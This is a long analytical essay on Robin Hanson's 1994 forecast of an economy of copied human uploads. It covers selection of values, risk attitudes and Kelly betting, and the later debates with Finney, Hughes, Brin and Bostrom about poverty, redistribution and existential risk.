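Sorting eventually stops having much effect because few differences remain between people. In the example above, the clan needs another 99 periods to go from half the population to 99 percent, and after that almost everyone is a copy of the same person. Hanson thought further change would then depend on how far people's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

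This second stage is slower when measured in lifetimes, but it need not take long by the calendar. An upload running at about 260 times human speed, the figure Hanson used for his miniature bodies, lives through ten years in two weeks. He also expected members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from one another. As evidence, he said that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart, though he gave no source. He concluded that upload values might evolve "very fast indeed".

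The sorting stage is much better supported than the drift stage. It assumes only that copying is cheap and that people differ in ways we can already observe. The drift stage depends on what happens to a human mind after several lifetimes of work, which nobody knows. Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, or gradually lose the ability to learn.

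### The motives Hanson predicted

Hanson measured success in money because money buys copies directly. He expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour values that give a lineage the highest long-term financial return on everything it pays for, including new copies, new skills and leisure.

The population would value life even when it was hard or short, and would accept low pay. These traits let Ann's copies displace Beth's. The label "workaholic" came after the article, which does not say that uploads would stop resting.

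Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that adds less to long-run productivity than it costs. Suppose a free afternoon each week costs an upload $2,000 a year in lost fees. If the rest helps her draft better contracts and earn an extra $2,500, competition gives her no reason to give it up. If she earns only an extra $500, a clan that works through the afternoon will have more money for copies. Her enjoyment of the afternoon affects the outcome only through her output. Hanson also did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because a mind worn down by poverty earns less.

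Uploads who avoid copying themselves would come to hold a smaller share of total wealth and make up a smaller share of the population. Hanson thought that uploads who "go wild in copying", simply because they like having copies around, would become more numerous for a while but then also fall behind in both wealth and numbers.

Suppose two clans are equal in size, and one doubles its numbers overnight by spending the money that would have paid for training. Its copies earn less from then on, so it grows by 4 percent a period while the other clan grows by 5 percent. The clan that kept training catches up after about 73 periods, or six years if a period is a month, and then pulls further ahead. Unlike runaway replicators as usually pictured, the winners in Hanson's account may have no special fondness for copies of themselves. They make a copy when it is the best investment available.

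Selection would also change attitudes to death. Hanson imagined making a copy for a venture that would pay well if it succeeded but would probably fail, leaving the copy evicted from its hardware. Many people would refuse because they would regard this as dying. Others might think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copy was made.

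If each such venture costs $10,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $200,000, a clan that sends out 100 copies spends $1 million and can expect to earn $2 million. About 90 of the copies end. A clan that cannot bear this forgoes the profit, so Hanson expected selection to favour minds that think of a copy's end as a loss of memories.

Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, because it is deeply ingrained. Early uploading technology probably could not create a baby's brain or correctly model how a child's brain develops. Even when it could, raising a child would be a poor investment compared with copying a trained adult. Children bring new perspectives, but he thought adults could usually supply those more cheaply. So the most successful clans would have little interest in having children.

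Hanson also warned that thieves who obtained one copy of an upload could make millions of duplicates and torture them into working. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security, even preferring physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke into them.

### Betting the clan

In footnote 13 of the article, Hanson also thought evolution should favour minds that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. A risk-neutral person values an even chance of two million dollars as much as a certain million. Over short independent periods, however, the same minds should value returns roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth counts as much as the last.

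A repeated bet shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a player can stake any share *f* of her wealth on heads at even odds, round after round. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. In a long run of play she wins about six rounds in ten, so her wealth typically grows each round by a factor of

(1 + *f*)⁰·⁶ × (1 − *f*)⁰·⁴.

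The share that makes this factor largest also makes the average logarithm of her wealth largest. It is one fifth.

| Share staked each round | Growth of average wealth | Typical growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Staking everything gives the highest average because a few players become very rich. After ten rounds, only about one player in 165 has any money left, but she has 1,024 times her original stake, which brings the average for all players to about six times what they started with.

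In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with these odds. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could keep up to $250, but only 21 percent reached that maximum, 28 percent went bust, and 18 of the 61 staked everything on a single flip. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in the 1950s and under which a player of this game would stake a fifth of their money on each flip. If these people had been the first uploads and the game had been their livelihood, more than a quarter of the clans would have disappeared in half an hour.

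The experiment also helps with a puzzle in Hanson's footnote, which is that long-term risk neutrality seems to lead to ruin. If wealth had no limit, a player who cared only about her average final wealth would stake everything in every round. Hanson's qualification about the wealth of the world resolves this, because no lineage can own more than the world's total wealth. The experiment's $250 limit has the same effect. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player who steadily stakes 10 to 20 percent of her money has about a 95 percent chance of reaching it. A player who always stakes everything needs four wins in a row, so her chance is 13 percent. With a ceiling and enough time to reach it, moderate betting is better even for someone who values every dollar equally.

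Hanson refined the prediction in a second message the same day (1997). Selection should produce very little aversion to risks that strike individuals separately, but strong, logarithmic aversion to risks that strike the whole population at once. He suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague.

Suppose each of a clan's 1,000 copies stakes its existence on a separate coin with a 60 percent chance of winning. About 600 win and double, so the clan grows to roughly 1,200. If all 1,000 bet on the same coin instead, the clan has a 40 percent chance of being wiped out. Selection would therefore favour minds that are casual about their own survival but very careful about anything that could kill every copy.

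### Which investors end up with the money?

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a similar contest among investors in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), which Hanson recommended to the Extropians along with Hansson and Stuart's paper. They asked who ends up rich when traders follow different rules for saving and investing. In their later summary, a trader eventually owns everything if his rule gives the highest expected growth in his share of total wealth. A trader has such a rule if he values consumption logarithmically, has correct expectations and is at least as willing to save as anyone else.

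Hanson drew the conclusion that the future belonged to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", and contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate science fiction. (In the same message he credited Hansson and Stuart with findings about age that are in fact Rogers's.)

Later work supports only part of this description. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. In these markets, a trader's survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitude to risk. Traders who wrongly think an outcome impossible give up their wealth in that outcome to have more in others, so they are left with nothing if it occurs.

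When markets are incomplete, even a trader with accurate beliefs may lose some of his share of the wealth. If over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, he may sensibly save less and spend more now, which shrinks his share. So patience and accurate beliefs are fairly safe predictions where uploads can trade freely in all kinds of risk, while the logarithmic attitude to risk depends more on the details of the market.

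Selection of this kind can also be very slow. In calibrations reported in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), investors with mistaken beliefs eventually lose out, but at an "excessively slow" pace. The paper also finds that slight differences in preferences can allow an irrational investor to dominate. Hanson took a similar view of human markets in *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that funds following something close to the Kelly rule should eventually dominate asset prices, but that a century of large financial markets had not been nearly long enough for this to happen, mainly because funds had limited ability and willingness to reinvest most of their gains.

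In the coin game, a clan that stakes 20 percent grows by 2.0 percent a round, and one that stakes 10 percent grows by 1.5 percent. If the faster-growing clan starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, it would need about 900 rounds to reach half, or 75 years at one round a month. Beth's copies, by contrast, leave the legal trade as soon as the wage drops below $50,000. Hanson's predictions should therefore come true at very different speeds, if they come true at all. Minds that refuse low pay would vanish from competitive trades within a few years of cheap copying, while minds that are somewhat too cautious or too bold with money might last for generations.

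### Drift, persuasion and sameness

This assumes that a copy who starts out willing to be copied stays willing. A new copy of Ann starts with Ann's values, but she may not still have them after five years of drafting contracts for $15,000. In the earlier example, a clan loses its whole advantage if about one member in 22 turns against copying in each period. If a period is a month, that is a high rate of disillusionment, but perhaps not an impossible one for people who work hard for little pay and were chosen partly for being pliable.

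Hanson suggested that if old uploads become unable to learn, trainers might invest only in backups saved at an earlier age. A lender worried about disillusionment could likewise make every new copy from a backup of Ann saved while she was still keen. Whatever happened to the working copies would then not affect the next batch.

But this remedy also stops the second stage of Hanson's evolution, because a population always restarted from the same file cannot drift. Values would change only when someone decided that an older copy made a better template and replaced the file. That is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and the direction of change depends on what the breeders want.

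A separate difficulty is that ideas can evolve in their own right as they pass between people. Hanson discussed such ideas as "memes". He argued that humans can inherit openness to other people's values, so families that pick up harmful ideas too easily will leave fewer descendants. He added that copying uploads transmits values so reliably that memes would have even less influence on them.

Rogers was more cautious about humans. He thought a model of natural selection would predict preferences less accurately where culture shapes them, though the difference may be small.

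Reliable copying protects values only at the moment of copying. Afterwards a copy talks to other people, who may change its values, so it matters whether ideas spread faster than clans grow. Blume and Easley (2008) make a similar comparison for traders in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from one another faster than they trade, and their conversations then affect the market more than shifts in wealth do. In large financial markets, trading may be much faster than learning, so shifts in wealth should matter more.

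By that standard, uploads who copy themselves once a month and talk every day look more like the house buyers of Ithaca. Members of a clan also think alike, so an argument that convinces one copy of Ann that her life is degrading will probably convince many of the others. Hanson could still be right in the long run, because clans unmoved by such arguments would keep growing, and lenders would prefer them. Persuasion makes the outcome much harder to predict over the eight years of the sorting example than over a century.

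The sameness of a clan may also be a disadvantage in itself. Hanson accepted that a large copy family could do badly in creative work, but his theory of risk implies a more general problem. Suppose the 1,000 copies who must each stake their existence on the biased coin now all face the same flip. If they reason alike, they all bet on heads, the better bet, and the first tails destroys the clan.

If the copies disagree, and 600 bet on heads and 400 on tails, the clan will have 1,200 members after heads or 800 after tails. Staking a fifth of the clan's wealth on heads would give the same results, so the divided clan grows by about 2 percent a round, the best rate possible, even though 400 of its members are making a bad bet every time.

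Selection would therefore favour some disagreement wherever clans face large shared risks that they cannot hedge in another way. A clan might get this disagreement from copies who have diverged, which makes Hanson's remark about copies trying to be different more important than he claimed. Or the economy might keep many clans, each with its own blind spots.

Prices push in the same direction. In a model by Blume and Easley, the profitability of each kind of firm depends on how much capital the other kinds hold, so inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones and the market may never settle. Something similar could happen with minds. When nearly every contract lawyer is a copy of Ann, skill at the tasks Ann does badly becomes scarce, and a client who needs it may pay a lawyer who isn't a copy of Ann well above $15,000.

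## How did transhumanists respond between 1994 and 2007?

In the first dozen years after the article appeared, most of the people who argued with Hanson about it were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Some doubted that wages would fall. The two most searching replies came from Hal Finney and the bioethicist James Hughes, who both more or less accepted the forecast. Finney asked in 2000 whether copies would want the world their copying produced, and Hughes attacked Hanson in 2004 for seeming to recommend that world.

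### From magazine to web

Hanson thanked Moravec, Vinge, Finney, More and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, for comments on drafts. He also credited earlier discussions with the economist David Friedman and with Ralph Merkle, who had written about uploading for *Extropy*.

The article soon reached the web. Joe Strout, who ran a site about uploading, converted it to HTML on 21 June 1995, and by September 1996 Hanson was sending people to a copy on his page at Caltech. KurzweilAI.net, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, reprinted it on 5 June 2001.

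Even on the Extropians list, people continued to discuss uploads without having read Hanson's article. In September 1996, when a member predicted that prosperity would slow population growth, Hanson replied that this gave everyone some breathing space but that uploads would remove it. Dan Clemmensen, who thought of an upload as the digital continuation of one biological person, did not see why uploads would multiply faster than people. Hanson answered that digital minds are easy to copy and gave him the address of the article.

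A year later YakWaxx (1997), in *The Upload Economy*, told the list that people themselves would be the product in an uploaded society ("that product is you"). Others would copy a person for her sense of humour or her grasp of quantum theory, and those who marketed themselves best would be copied most. Anders Sandberg pointed out that Hanson had already reached much the same conclusion, and YakWaxx acknowledged that the idea wasn't original.

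YakWaxx added one idea to Hanson's, that people might copy only the parts of a mind they liked and paste them into themselves. Sandberg explained that Hanson treated minds as indivisible, because something like a sense of humour arises from the whole neural network and is not stored separately. Sandberg thought minds would probably remain indivisible until people learned to reverse-engineer them.

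Writers repeatedly doubted that uploads would remain separate and unmodified. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, suggested that uploads might find it easy to rewrite their own code and link themselves to one another. In 2007 the transhumanist Giulio Prisco predicted that minds would merge, split and swap memories until the line between humans and uploads disappeared. Hanson had already granted in 1994 that his forecast would stop applying once people could do such things, so the disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to reach that point. Prisco expected the first uploads to appear in a society much like the present one, where existing economic models would still apply.

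Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, used "the Spike" for the point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee. In December 1999 he told the list that Hanson had once found his book *The Spike* inconsistent. In it he had promised that machines able to build goods from atoms would bring a gift economy, while also taking seriously Hanson's picture of uploads competing for scarce resources. Broderick was inclined to side with Sandberg, who saw room in the solar system for huge numbers of uploads. In 2004, however, he quoted a message in which Hanson saw "very little chance" that people would stop copying before the typical copy was near subsistence. Hanson's complaint is fair, because copying could outrun even that kind of abundance, though people who limited their copying could still give each other gifts.

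In *Wetwares* (2003), the literary scholar Richard Doyle quoted the article's advice to diversify one's assets before uploads arrive, as an example of how writing about uploading lets an imagined future affect present-day markets.

Economists mostly stayed away. In his closing remarks to *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson explained why he had not pursued them. He had begun the original article over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate economics, and did not submit it to an economics journal because he thought it too informal. A few years later he tried formal modelling, and Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the list that the mathematics confirmed "simple intuitions". But he found that economists had little interest, and he was advised that continuing would hurt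 his career, even at a university as eclectic as George Mason. He turned to other work and got tenure.

Hanson gave a more general reason in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He wrote that it is hard to say anything rigorous about the more distant future, and that academics avoid the subject so that nobody will confuse them with the "sloppy wishful thinkers" who dominate it. His university web page still lists the 1994 article under *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. Partly because academics avoided the subject, some of the closest early scrutiny of the article's labour economics came from a software developer on a mailing list.

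### The meek and the displaced

In July 2000, members of the Extropians list argued about uploads for more than a week. Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list, expected many people to object to companies using conscious machines as slaves. Hanson was less confident, noting that the first upload might be a cryonics patient, who is legally dead, and that a company might keep its uploads from talking to ordinary people. He wrote that this "might not be right", but that people can be remarkably blind when it suits them.

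He then asked whom a company would upload if it were spending a billion dollars and hoping to sell billions of copies. It would want someone clever and tough, but many people are both, so it would also look for someone who accepts a modest life, does not mind being switched off, and would never think of revolting if treated reasonably. He concluded that the meek "may well inherit the earth".

This adds a different kind of selection to the one in the 1994 article, where Ann's copies displaced Beth's because Ann would work for less. In this case, customers prefer a mind that does not make them uneasy, and they might pay extra for it. A mild temperament spreads in both cases, but a company that owns its uploads doesn't need them to find the deal attractive.

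Bradbury also thought that campaigners might persuade the public to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson called this crazy and asked why, if campaigners could do that, they had not already persuaded everyone to prefer labour from poor countries or rain forests. Such preferences shift a few purchases, but he did not think they could hold when a human costs $50,000 a year and an upload $500. When Bradbury doubted that anyone could use 15,000 copies of one accountant, Hanson replied that if humans earn a lot, an upload need only be as good as they are.

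Finney expected displaced workers to vote for restrictions on uploads, much as they oppose immigration. Hanson replied that key questions included how much of people's wealth lay outside their wages, and how hard other nations would try to stop a country that could make most of its citizens rich by allowing uploads.

### Finney's objection

Hanson had argued in 1994 that poverty among highly copied uploads "would not be a bad thing from their point of view". Their choice to copy themselves would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents prefer having children to a life of leisure.

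On 15 July 2000 Finney denied that their choice would show this. Every new copy lowers the wages of the others, so whoever makes it imposes a cost mostly on other people, which economists call an externality. Each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Yet each would be willing to add one or two copies of itself, perhaps because a third party paid for them. These individually rational decisions would together produce a world that none of the uploads wanted.

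The uploads earn a total of $1 billion in both of Finney's worlds. Suppose clients always spend that much on this kind of work, and one of the thousand uploads makes a copy. Each of the 1,001 then earns about $999,001. The upload and her copy together earn $998,002 more than she used to earn alone, and the other 999 uploads together earn $998,002 less. Copying doesn't raise the uploads' total income, but every upload has a strong reason to do it.

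The group ends up worse off because each copy needs hardware. At $500 a year per upload, the figure Hanson had used the day before, a thousand uploads would have $999.5 million left after running costs, and a million uploads would have $500 million.

Hanson replied about forty minutes later that he was only applying a large literature on the economics of population. In a competitive market, making a better product hurts competitors, but economists call this a "pecuniary" externality, one that works only through prices, and do not count it as a net loss. In the example, each of the thousand original uploads loses $999 in wages, and clients save the same amount on each. The new copy does nearly a million dollars' worth of work on $500 of hardware, so total wealth rises, as Hanson had said.

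All of this is correct, but Finney had not denied it. He had asked whether the copies' choices reveal what they want, and Hanson's reply does not answer that. The comparison with parents does not help much either. Parents who choose a child over leisure bear most of the burden themselves, while in Finney's case other uploads bear nearly all of it. A copy might be glad to exist and still wish there were far fewer copies like her.

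Finney showed that uploads could fall into this trap, but he didn't show that they would see it as one. A clan that wanted to be numerous would make the same choices as a clan that was trapped. Hanson's 1994 article mentions that some clans might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices, though this would help little if a clan had rivals in the same trade.

Finney then asked whether copying would still make everyone rich if uploads counted equally with others and shared in any redistribution, or whether the wealth came from transferring value away from the copies. Hanson answered that there is some redistribution under which "every creature, upload or not, is better off".

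Bradbury still objected that people do not expect to compete with their own children for work, and asked why he would allow anyone to copy his skills. On 17 July, Hanson argued that competition makes some groups lose, but that in the simplest standard models the winners gain more than the losers lose. Someone who knew how much each person had won or lost could therefore arrange transfers that left everyone better off. He admitted that such transfers typically do not happen, though taxes and court settlements sometimes bring them about. Even without them, he argued, people could gain by diversifying their assets.

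Diversifying works for people who own assets before uploads arrive. A new copy starts with nothing, or with a debt for her own hardware, so she would have to rely on the transfers that Hanson said were rare. He had also written in 1994 that political systems had often failed to find such deals and could well fail again.

Another member, who signed as xgl, argued that if each additional mind produces more than it consumes, everyone must become wealthier on average, and falling wages would be at most temporary. But xgl confused total wealth with average wealth. A copy who earns $1,000 and costs $500 to run adds to the total, but she lowers the average in any group whose members each have more than $500 to spare.

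By then, Hanson and Finney were no longer disagreeing about economics. Hanson also told Finney that people who argue against having more children mainly do so by invoking an ethical rule, such as maximising wealth per person, however few people that leaves.

### Hughes's charge

Hughes taught at Trinity College in Connecticut and wanted transhumanists to take social democracy seriously. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he used Hanson's article as an example of the libertarian outlook he was criticising. By his account, Hanson expected uploads to outclass ordinary humans, who would lose their jobs. An enormous population of uploads would work for the price of electricity and disk space, ruled by the few most successful. Hughes called this a "dismal, elitist utopia" and said that Hanson dismissed redistribution and judged everything by gross domestic product.

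Hanson came across these pages in March 2006 and posted a reply to the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list. The argument continued into April. In June 2007 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, published an edited transcript with closing remarks from both men.

Most of Hanson's corrections are sound. He had said that uploads would be cheaper than humans, not more capable. He had not mentioned gross domestic product. He had proposed a tax on uploads to compensate people who lost out. When he spoke of inequality among uploads, he meant inequality in how many copies each person had, and he did not predict that a few very rich uploads would rule the rest.

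Hughes had more support in the text on that last point than either of them noticed. Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads would run at very different speeds, that strong social hierarchies might develop, and that some uploads might be "gods" in comparison to others. This passing remark about speed is far from a forecast of upload aristocracy, but a reader could get the idea of an elite from it.

### Forecast or endorsement?

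Hanson described his article as "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis", which in economics means that it mainly tried to say what would happen, not what ought to. Economists usually begin with a model that has little regulation, because it is the simplest, and then see how different policies would change it. Hanson said he had taken the first step and left out most regulation because the subject was messy and he felt unsure about it. He objected to Hughes treating his silence on regulation as opposition to it, and wrote that by the same logic Hughes must also have concluded that Hanson was a racist, a sexist and a torturer of animals.

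Hughes did not believe the article was neutral. He thought Hanson was plainly excited about this future, since Hanson had called it a "dawn". He compared Hanson to Karl Marx, who also presented a paradise as the inevitable outcome of economic laws.

The title is weak evidence because its image of dawn refers to visibility. Hanson explained in his introduction that most of the future looked to him like fog, and that uploads excited him because their consequences seemed unusually clear, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog".

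Hughes could have made a better case from the end of the article, where Hanson advised readers to consider "sowing seeds of acceptance" of uploads and suggested that researchers help to speed up the technology so that the transition would be less sudden. Hanson also argued that delay would make inequality worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the earliest uploads would have a bigger head start. These passages are recommendations, and although they take up little of the article, as Hanson said, they all favour letting the transition happen.

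A reader can also reject them and still accept the rest. Someone who wants to ban uploading can accept every step from cheap copying to low wages, and would probably cite those steps in support of the ban. Hughes came close to doing this. He called the article "a very smart and foresightful scenario", and said he had attacked it because he thought the future it described could come about.

### Who would be poor?

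Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him several times which poor he meant. People could be human or upload, rich or poor, and the originals of many copies or of few. These distinctions make eight classes, and the answer to Hanson's question depends on the unit of counting.

As an invented example, suppose a retired human has an investment income of $30,000 and needs $20,000 to live, while each of the million copies in a clan earns $1,000 and needs $500.

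| How to count | The human | The clan | Who is poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $30,000 | $1,000 | The copy |
| Income compared with bare upkeep | 1.5 times | 2 times | The human |
| Income per clan | $30,000 | $1 billion | The human |

Hanson added that humans who could live far more cheaply by becoming uploads, but refuse to, may have a weaker claim to help. He also said that a few humans might still earn good wages from rare talents, even if they owned nothing else. In his view, the poorest of all in money terms would be the uploads that a law had prevented from existing.

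Hughes misread Hanson's position on taxing uploads. In the abstract of the 1994 article, Hanson wrote that people would do better to accept uploads, or "at worse" tax them, and Hughes took this as a grudging concession to the welfare state. It was grudging, but for a reason a social democrat might share. Hanson had explained in a footnote that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

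Hughes first answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", whatever their number or kind. When Hanson pressed him, Hughes said he did not have to sort out the cases before favouring a roughly equal society. Hanson replied that "equal society" was too vague for him to endorse, since he always wanted to know, "Equal in what?"

Hanson has the stronger argument on this point. A tax authority would have to decide whether Ann's copies are the poorest people in the economy or members of its richest family before it could tax them. Once Hughes considered this difficulty, he called it "a really serious problem for the future", because democracy assumes separate, continuous individuals. He suggested a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

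Hanson then tentatively suggested that copies would diverge quickly enough that they should mostly count as separate people, and that the higher cost of keeping a human alive should carry some weight, but much less if the human had turned down the chance to upload. Hughes partly agreed. He thought that people who refuse spinal repair or cochlear implants in future will have a weaker moral claim to special accommodation, and so would humans who refuse to upload. But he disliked any wording that made everyone who stayed biological sound undeserving.

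### Minds that might exist

The deepest disagreement was about people who do not exist yet. Hanson argued that the only way to raise upload wages far above the cost of running an upload is to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing. Hughes accepted that regulation would have this effect and compared it to compulsory schooling laws, which made children less useful as cheap labour and so weakened the economic motive for having them.

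Hughes argued that potential people have no rights, so limits on upload reproduction "would make perfect sense". He did not regard the uploads these limits would prevent as a loss. In his view, policy should aim at the greatest happiness for the beings who will exist, and there is no duty to create more.

Hanson thought that creating a creature whose life is worth living is a good deed, and that the people who created him deserved praise for it. Policies that greatly raised uploads' wages would prevent vast numbers of uploads from existing, which he considered a reason against such policies, though not necessarily a decisive one.

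Hughes asked Hanson whether he accepted the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people, because the total happiness would be greater. It got its name because most people recoil from it. Hanson answered that it "has never seemed repugnant to me".

The choice between Finney's two worlds depends on this. If an upload's life is worth living at any income above $500, and each doubling beyond that adds one unit of well-being, a copy earning $1 million has about 11 units and a copy earning $1,000 has one. The thousand rich copies then have about 11,000 units in total, and the million poor ones have a million. Someone who adds up well-being as Hanson does should prefer the poor world, which has about ninety times as much.

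But if life only becomes worth living above $1,000, the lives of the million poor copies have a total value of zero, and if the threshold is $1,100, their world is worse than an empty one. So the upload economy is good under Hanson's ethics only if life at subsistence is better than no life. Selection complicates that judgment, because it favours minds that value life even when it is hard.

Hughes holds that policy should serve everyone who will exist. But policy also decides how many will exist, so a government could meet his standard by allowing only a handful of very happy uploads. Hughes might well accept that, but Hanson would ask about all the other uploads the policy had kept from existing.

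### Brin's plankton

The journal invited the science fiction novelist David Brin to comment. Brin complained that neither Hanson nor Hughes had tried to restate the other's position until the other agreed with it, which he thought should come first in an argument. He thought Hughes had wrongly blamed Hanson for the future he described, and that people had to study what would happen without intervention before deciding how to intervene. Brin also misattributed Hughes's complaint about "unaccountable elites" to Hanson.

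Brin then described Hanson's forecast in ecological terms. Biologists distinguish r-strategists, species that produce vast numbers of offspring and lose most of them, from K-strategists, which have few and nurture them carefully. Brin thought Hanson's economy resembled the early sea, a simple environment where fast breeders use up the available resources and careful parents have no obvious place. The economy's inhabitants would consider it moral to copy themselves whenever they could and immoral for anyone to stop them.

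He expected predators to emerge next. A few uploads would stumble on a way to live off others and multiply rapidly, whether or not the humans who owned the computers had forbidden it. This adds to Hanson's account, in which lineages mostly grow by earning a good return. Hanson had worried about thieves who steal an upload and put its copies to work, but he treated them as a security problem. If stealing is more profitable than honouring contracts, selection will favour thieves and whatever motives make an upload good at stealing or hard to rob.

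The comparison with breeding strategies fits less well. Animals must choose between having many offspring and preparing them well, because each young animal needs its own care. An upload's training has to be paid for only once, and every later copy already has it. Ann can make vast numbers of copies, each with a lawyer's education.

That weakens Brin's remedy as well. He suggested taxing rapid reproduction, or making the uploads' world more like dry land, with complex, somewhat dangerous surroundings and islands of calm for childhood. He expected such a world to reward raising a few capable children. It might, if flexible young minds could do things that copies of trained adults could not, but Hanson had doubted that in 1994.

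### Where the two men ended up

Hughes conceded more. He apologised for his polemical tone, was "delighted" to hear that Hanson did not consider himself a libertarian, and accepted that Hanson's purpose had been mainly academic. He still doubted that the article was free of value judgments, because Hanson had left out so many ways democratic governments might change the outcome. The two also argued about whether anyone could enforce wage and copying laws, and agreed that enforcement would require global governance.

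Hanson granted that his scenario was frightening and that people could get hurt. He said it should trouble conservatives as much as the left, since he expected almost no children and possibly far more male uploads than female ones. He did not retract any of the forecast, and Hughes had not really asked him to. But he never returned to the claim Finney had challenged, that the copies would find their poverty acceptable because they had chosen it.

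Hughes closed by inviting Hanson to write about how to bring about a future that people would want. He recommended Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" as a model and called it a more careful response to Hanson than his own.

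## Could selection remove the things that make life good?

In the essay that Hughes recommended, Bostrom worried that competition could take nearly everything that makes life worth having from the minds in such an economy. This concerned him more than low wages did, and he had already classed the danger with nuclear war and asteroid strikes.

Bostrom (2002) made that classification in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers disasters in which nobody dies. Borrowing from T. S. Eliot, he called sudden extinction a "bang" and a slower failure a "whimper". In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises and evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things people value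 have disappeared or survive only in tiny amounts.

Only two whimpers seemed significantly probable to him. One was conquest by aliens, which he was willing to leave to later generations. The other was evolution eroding "our core values", which he thought should weigh heavily in long-term planning because it might be impossible to stop once it had begun. He gave no separate probability for this erosion, but his "subjective opinion" was that putting the combined probability of all existential risks below 25 percent would be misguided.

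An appendix sets out the reasoning in eleven steps, which Bostrom offered as a suggestive story, not a proof. Human evolution is slow because humans reproduce slowly. Uploads can copy themselves immediately, and they can also foresee which traits will succeed and adopt them early. The argument depends on the supposition that the most productive way to live is not one that people value. If so, anyone who spends resources on unproductive activities, whom Bostrom called a "hobbyist", will fall behind. Bostrom did not claim to know that the supposition was true, only that nobody had good grounds for ruling it out.

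### What Bostrom took from Hanson

Bostrom (2004) gives the full argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He had circulated a draft in May 2001 and thanked Hanson for comments. One note cites Hanson's 1994 article, as an analysis of the economics of uploading, to support the claim that unlimited copying would drive average income down until frequent copying became impossible. Two other notes cite a later Hanson paper about a race to colonise space. The 2002 survey instead cites the 1994 article alongside a scenario in which a single upload makes itself ever more intelligent and takes over.

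In his notes, Bostrom therefore credits Hanson with the forecast about income but not with the argument about the selection of values, though he uses both. He argued that preventing harmful mutations would not be enough, because some people alive today would surely upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to get ahead. Their kind would then multiply and eventually dominate. This is the sorting stage of Hanson's argument, but Bostrom gives no citation for it, perhaps because he thought it too obvious to need one.

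However, Bostrom raised the new question of whether the minds that survived selection would have anything worth valuing. Hanson had expected the selected uploads to think their lives worth living, and he accepted their judgment.

### Minds that outsource themselves, and minds that only work

Bostrom described two ways this could happen. In the first, which he called "The Mindless Outsourcers", neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Standardised parts work together more easily, so competition favours standardisation. An upload such as Ann, the contract lawyer, might begin by renting an arithmetic module to do her accounts. Next she rents a language module to phrase her contracts, and finally an executive module that examines her goals and runs her life. Each step saves money, so uploads who insist on doing these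 things themselves lose out to those who outsource them.

At the end of this process, the economy might contain intricate structures, some of them far cleverer than any human, but no conscious beings. Bostrom compared them to corporations and states, which are highly complex but have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. He objected to the machines' lack of consciousness, which would leave nobody to benefit from the wealth they produced, and not to their replacing biological humans.

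The scenario fails if minds organized roughly like human ones are the most efficient. For example, an arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module so closely that swapping parts would never be worthwhile. Bostrom granted that this was possible but saw no compelling reason to be confident of it. The scenario also requires engineers who can take minds apart, and Hanson had said that his own forecast would stop applying once people could do that. So cheap copying alone would not produce the outsourcers, though they might come after the upload economy.

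The second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", requires less than the first. The minds stay whole and conscious, but humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenthood disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Life might then consist of drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Hanson had already predicted that uploads would give up frills, but he expected them to keep any leisure that raised their output enough to make up for the time it took. Bostrom's scenario is the extreme case in which no leisure does so. That seems unlikely for the first uploads, since a complete copy of a human brain probably needs some rest and company to work well. It becomes more plausible after many rounds of drift or redesign.

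### Why play might not last

Bostrom objected to what he called the "Panglossian view", the trust that evolution will keep play and art because it produced them. One of his objections was that past progress may have been luck. If life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, intelligent observers would still find themselves on one of the rest, looking back on a record of unbroken success.

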